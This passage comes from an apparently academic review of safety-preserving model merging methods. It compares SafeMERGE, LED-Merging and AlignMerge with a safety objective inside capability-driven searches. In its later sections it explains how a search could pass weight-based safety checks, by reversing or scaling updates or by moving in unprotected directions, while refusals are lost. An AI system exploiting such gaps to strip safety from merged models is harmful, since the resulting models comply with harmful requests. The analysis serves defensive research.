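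| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 18.2% | 25.3% | 8.2% | 70.1% | 72.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.2% | 22.1% | 10.1% | 77.0% | 78.4% |

The repair removed most of the harm with almost no loss of accuracy. Three of the models ended up safer than they had been before fine-tuning, presumably because the safe copies had received extra safety training. A second classifier, ShieldGemma, gave nearly the same rates, so the gains don't depend on one classifier's errors. The researchers chose the thresholds on the test prompts, but when they repeated the choice for one model on a separate fifth of the data, they got about the same value. They did not test jailbreaks.

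The method would be harder to apply to a merge of full experts. The fine-tuning here had changed only two attention matrices in each layer, whereas full experts usually differ in their feed-forward weights too. In Zong and colleagues' transplants, feed-forward weights restored more refusals than attention weights did.

The cosine test also has two gaps that a search could exploit. One is that it can't distinguish an update from its reverse, because reversing the update also reverses CΔW and leaves the cosine unchanged. In the example, an update of (−4, −3) also has a cosine of 0.8 and passes, even if alignment training had raised the first output and this update lowers it. Djuhera and colleagues say the test catches updates opposed to the safety direction, but their formula doesn't detect them.

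The cosine also ignores the size of a change. Djuhera and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a large change is not necessarily unsafe, and using Euclidean distance instead reduced Llama-3.1's GSM8K accuracy to 42.1%. But a search could therefore double every coefficient in a recipe without changing the test result.

### Keeping conflicting changes apart

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, protect individual weights, which they call neurons. The name stands for location, election and disjoint merging.

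In the location step, each model processes example questions and answers for its task, and the method scores every weight by the absolute value of weight × gradient. This approximates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.10, while a weight of 0.9 with a gradient of 0.05 scores 0.045. The election step keeps a weight for a task only if it ranks near the top in both the base and the fine-tuned model. The disjoint step drops any weight elected for more than one task. If weights 1, 2 and 3 are elected for safety and weights 3 and 4 for mathematics, the merge takes changes to weights 1 and 2 from the safety-trained parent and to weight 4 from the mathematics expert. Weight 3 and all weights elected for neither task return to their base values.

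The table shows the results for a merge of two Mistral models. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests.

| Model | HarmBench compliance | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 54.8% | 50.2% |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 46.0% | 75.4% |
| TIES merge | 62.0% | 59.2% |
| LED-Merging without the disjoint step | 63.0% | 72.9% |
| LED-Merging | 16.0% | 50.3% |

LED-Merging complied far less often than either parent, but it lost the mathematics expert's entire advantage. The disjoint step accounts for most of both effects. Ma and colleagues found a large overlap between the weights important for safety and those important for mathematics or code, which helps explain why separating them reduces performance. The step also discards safety training wherever the tasks overlap, because the base model here has only been pre-trained.

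A merge of three Llama-3 parents gave a similar result. It complied with 20.8% of harmful requests, compared with 21.5% for the instruct parent. It solved 52.4% of GSM8K problems, compared with 81.1% for the instruct parent and 79.0% for the mathematics expert. These figures don't fit the abstract's claim that the method preserves 95% of utility, and the body of the paper reports that only 66.3% was preserved in mathematics. The merge did better on code, scoring 44.6% on one programming test, compared with 33.6% for the code expert.

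### Penalizing movement in sensitive directions

*Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) presents AlignMerge, a method that protects certain directions in the space of weights. AlignMerge starts from an instruction-tuned model and uses safety prompts to compute Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in the weights alters the model's output probabilities. It takes the few directions with the largest effects as the "alignment subspace".

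The method then looks for the change δ to the starting model that minimizes

distance to the experts + λ₁ × movement in the alignment subspace + λ₂ × shortfall in alignment

Fisher information weights both the distance and the movement. The last term is zero unless the model's alignment score falls below a chosen minimum, and then it grows with the square of the shortfall. This score, the Alignment Quality Index (AQI), measures how cleanly the model's internal states separate safe answers from unsafe ones.

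An example with one expert and two directions shows how the movement penalty works. Suppose the expert differs from the starting model by 1 in each direction, and only the first direction is sensitive. The method might then minimize (x − 1)² + 4x² in the first direction, which gives x = 0.2, and (y − 1)² in the second, which gives y = 1. The merge takes a fifth of the expert's change in the sensitive direction and all of it in the other. The penalty is a soft limit because making it stronger would shrink x further but never to exactly zero.

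The table shows results for LLaMA-3 8B.

| Model | Toxic answers | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.4% | 73.5 |
| Safety-trained parent | 6.1% | 69.2 |
| Two experts | 25.8% and 24.1% | 79.1 and 80.3 |
| Plain average | 22.7% | 78.4 |
| AlignMerge without the movement penalty | 14.7% | 79.1 |
| AlignMerge without the minimum score | 13.9% | 79.0 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3% | 79.6 |

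The merge was nearly as safe as the safety-trained parent and reasoned nearly as well as the better expert. How it became so safe is less clear, because the movement penalty resists any departure from the starting model in the sensitive directions, including a move towards the safer parent. The effect of the minimum score is also puzzling. The paper defines the minimum so that it can't exceed the starting model's AQI of 0.62. The version without this term scored 0.71, so the term should have had little to correct, yet removing it raised the rate of toxic answers from 8.3% to 13.9%. The experiments may have used a different minimum.

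Roy and colleagues also report lower toxicity than SafeMERGE (11.8%) and MergeAlign (10.5%), but they describe those methods differently from the original papers. They say SafeMERGE replaces whole layers based on a direct comparison with the safe model's update, and that MergeAlign tunes coefficients on synthetic safety data, which is closer to what Hammoud and colleagues did. The two figures may therefore not be results for the published methods.

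Roy and colleagues also misdescribe the evidence on ordinary merging. They say Hammoud and colleagues showed that merges can be highly misaligned "even when each component model is individually safe", but every pool in Hammoud and colleagues' search experiments contained a weakly aligned parent, either MAmmoTH or OpenBioLLM. In their next sentence, Roy and colleagues blame a single misaligned expert, which is what those experiments studied.

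### Constraints compared with a safety objective

The table compares these methods with scoring safety during the search.

| Method | What it needs | What the developer sets | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MergeAlign | A safety-trained model with the same base | Two coefficients | The share of alignment training added back |
| SafeMERGE | Aligned and unaligned versions, and a safe copy trained on safety examples | Cosine threshold, blending share | The direction of each layer's update |
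| LED-Merging | A safety-trained parent, and example answers for safety and each skill | Share of weights to elect, coefficients | Which weights each parent can change |
| AlignMerge | An aligned starting model, safety prompts and labelled answers | Two penalty strengths, minimum score | Movement in sensitive directions |
| Safety objective | Harmful prompts with reference refusals or a judge | Weight on safety, or a minimum score | Which candidates win, based on their behaviour |

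A constraint can guarantee only a property of the weights, such as a cosine above 0.7, and none of the four papers proves that satisfying its constraint preserves refusals. A safety objective offers no guarantee either, but it measures behaviour, so it can detect a loss of refusals from any cause, provided the test prompts reveal it. Constraints do have one statistical advantage, because a cosine computed from the weights has no sampling error. Even among 1,000 candidates, none will pass the check by chance, as some can with a short safety test.

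The main risk is that safety also depends on weights the method doesn't protect. Suppose a model refuses when two internal signals add up to at least 1.0, and on a harmful request they are 0.6 and 0.5. If the method protects only the weights that produce the first signal, a search can lower the second to 0.3. The total falls to 0.9 and the model complies, although no protected weight has changed.

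Real models may well be like this, since the SafeEvo experiments found more than one set of neurons that could produce refusals.

Gradients can also miss important weights. If a model already gives a refusal a probability of 0.999, the loss on that refusal is almost flat, so the prompt adds little to a weight's importance score. The scores then depend mostly on the prompts where the model is least certain. The scores also describe the model before merging. Fisher information approximates the effect of small changes, but recipes outside the averaging range can make large ones.

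### Inside a capability-seeking search

None of the four papers tests its method inside a search that selects only for capability. LED-Merging comes closest, because Ma and colleagues chose its settings by grid search and show how they affect the Mistral merge. Electing few of the safety parent's weights gave 7.8% compliance with harmful requests and 42.4% on GSM8K. The settings with the highest GSM8K score, 53.7%, gave more than 25% compliance, so a search that selected only for mathematics would choose them and more than triple the harmful answers. Compliance would still be far below the TIES merge's 62%, so LED-Merging would probably reduce the harm but not prevent it.

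A developer could repair only the winner of a search or repair every candidate before scoring it. Repairing only the winner takes little computation, but the repair may remove the ability that made it win, and another candidate might have been better after repair. Repairing every candidate avoids this problem because the search then scores the model that the developer would release. SafeMERGE's repair takes little enough computation for this, since it needs only a CPU once the safe copy exists. Roy and colleagues suggest a related approach for AlignMerge, which is to track movement in the alignment subspace while tuning the coefficients and reject any merge that moves too far. A CMA-ES search could rank rejected recipes last.

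Searching under a safety constraint gives the algorithm hundreds of chances to find unsafe merges that the constraint allows. It could enlarge or reverse updates and still pass SafeMERGE's test. Under AlignMerge, it could move freely in directions that the safety prompts did not mark. Even if a developer fixed the coefficient of MergeAlign's alignment vector at 1, the search could raise the expert's coefficient until the expert's changes overrode the refusals. In terms of Price's equation, a constraint can reduce the variation in safety among candidates, but if the more capable candidates still refuse less, selection will continue to favour them.

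A direct test could use Hammoud and colleagues' biomedical pool, where a capability-only search produced an unsafe merge. Researchers would run four kinds of search: capability alone, capability with a constraint, capability with a safety objective, and all three together. Each would get the same number of candidates and several random starts. The winning merges would be tested on new harmful prompts, jailbreaks and harmless questions that sound dangerous. Researchers would also test a random sample of the recipes the constraint allows, to measure how much safety the constraint preserves by itself and how much selection then removes.

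Such an experiment would cover only weight-mixing searches, because all four methods compare or combine weights that occupy the same position in each model. A layer-path search can drop a layer that refusal depends on while leaving the weights in every remaining layer unchanged, so a check on changes to those weights would not detect the loss. The equivalent constraint would prevent the search from skipping layers that refusal depends on, which the developer would first have to identify in that model.
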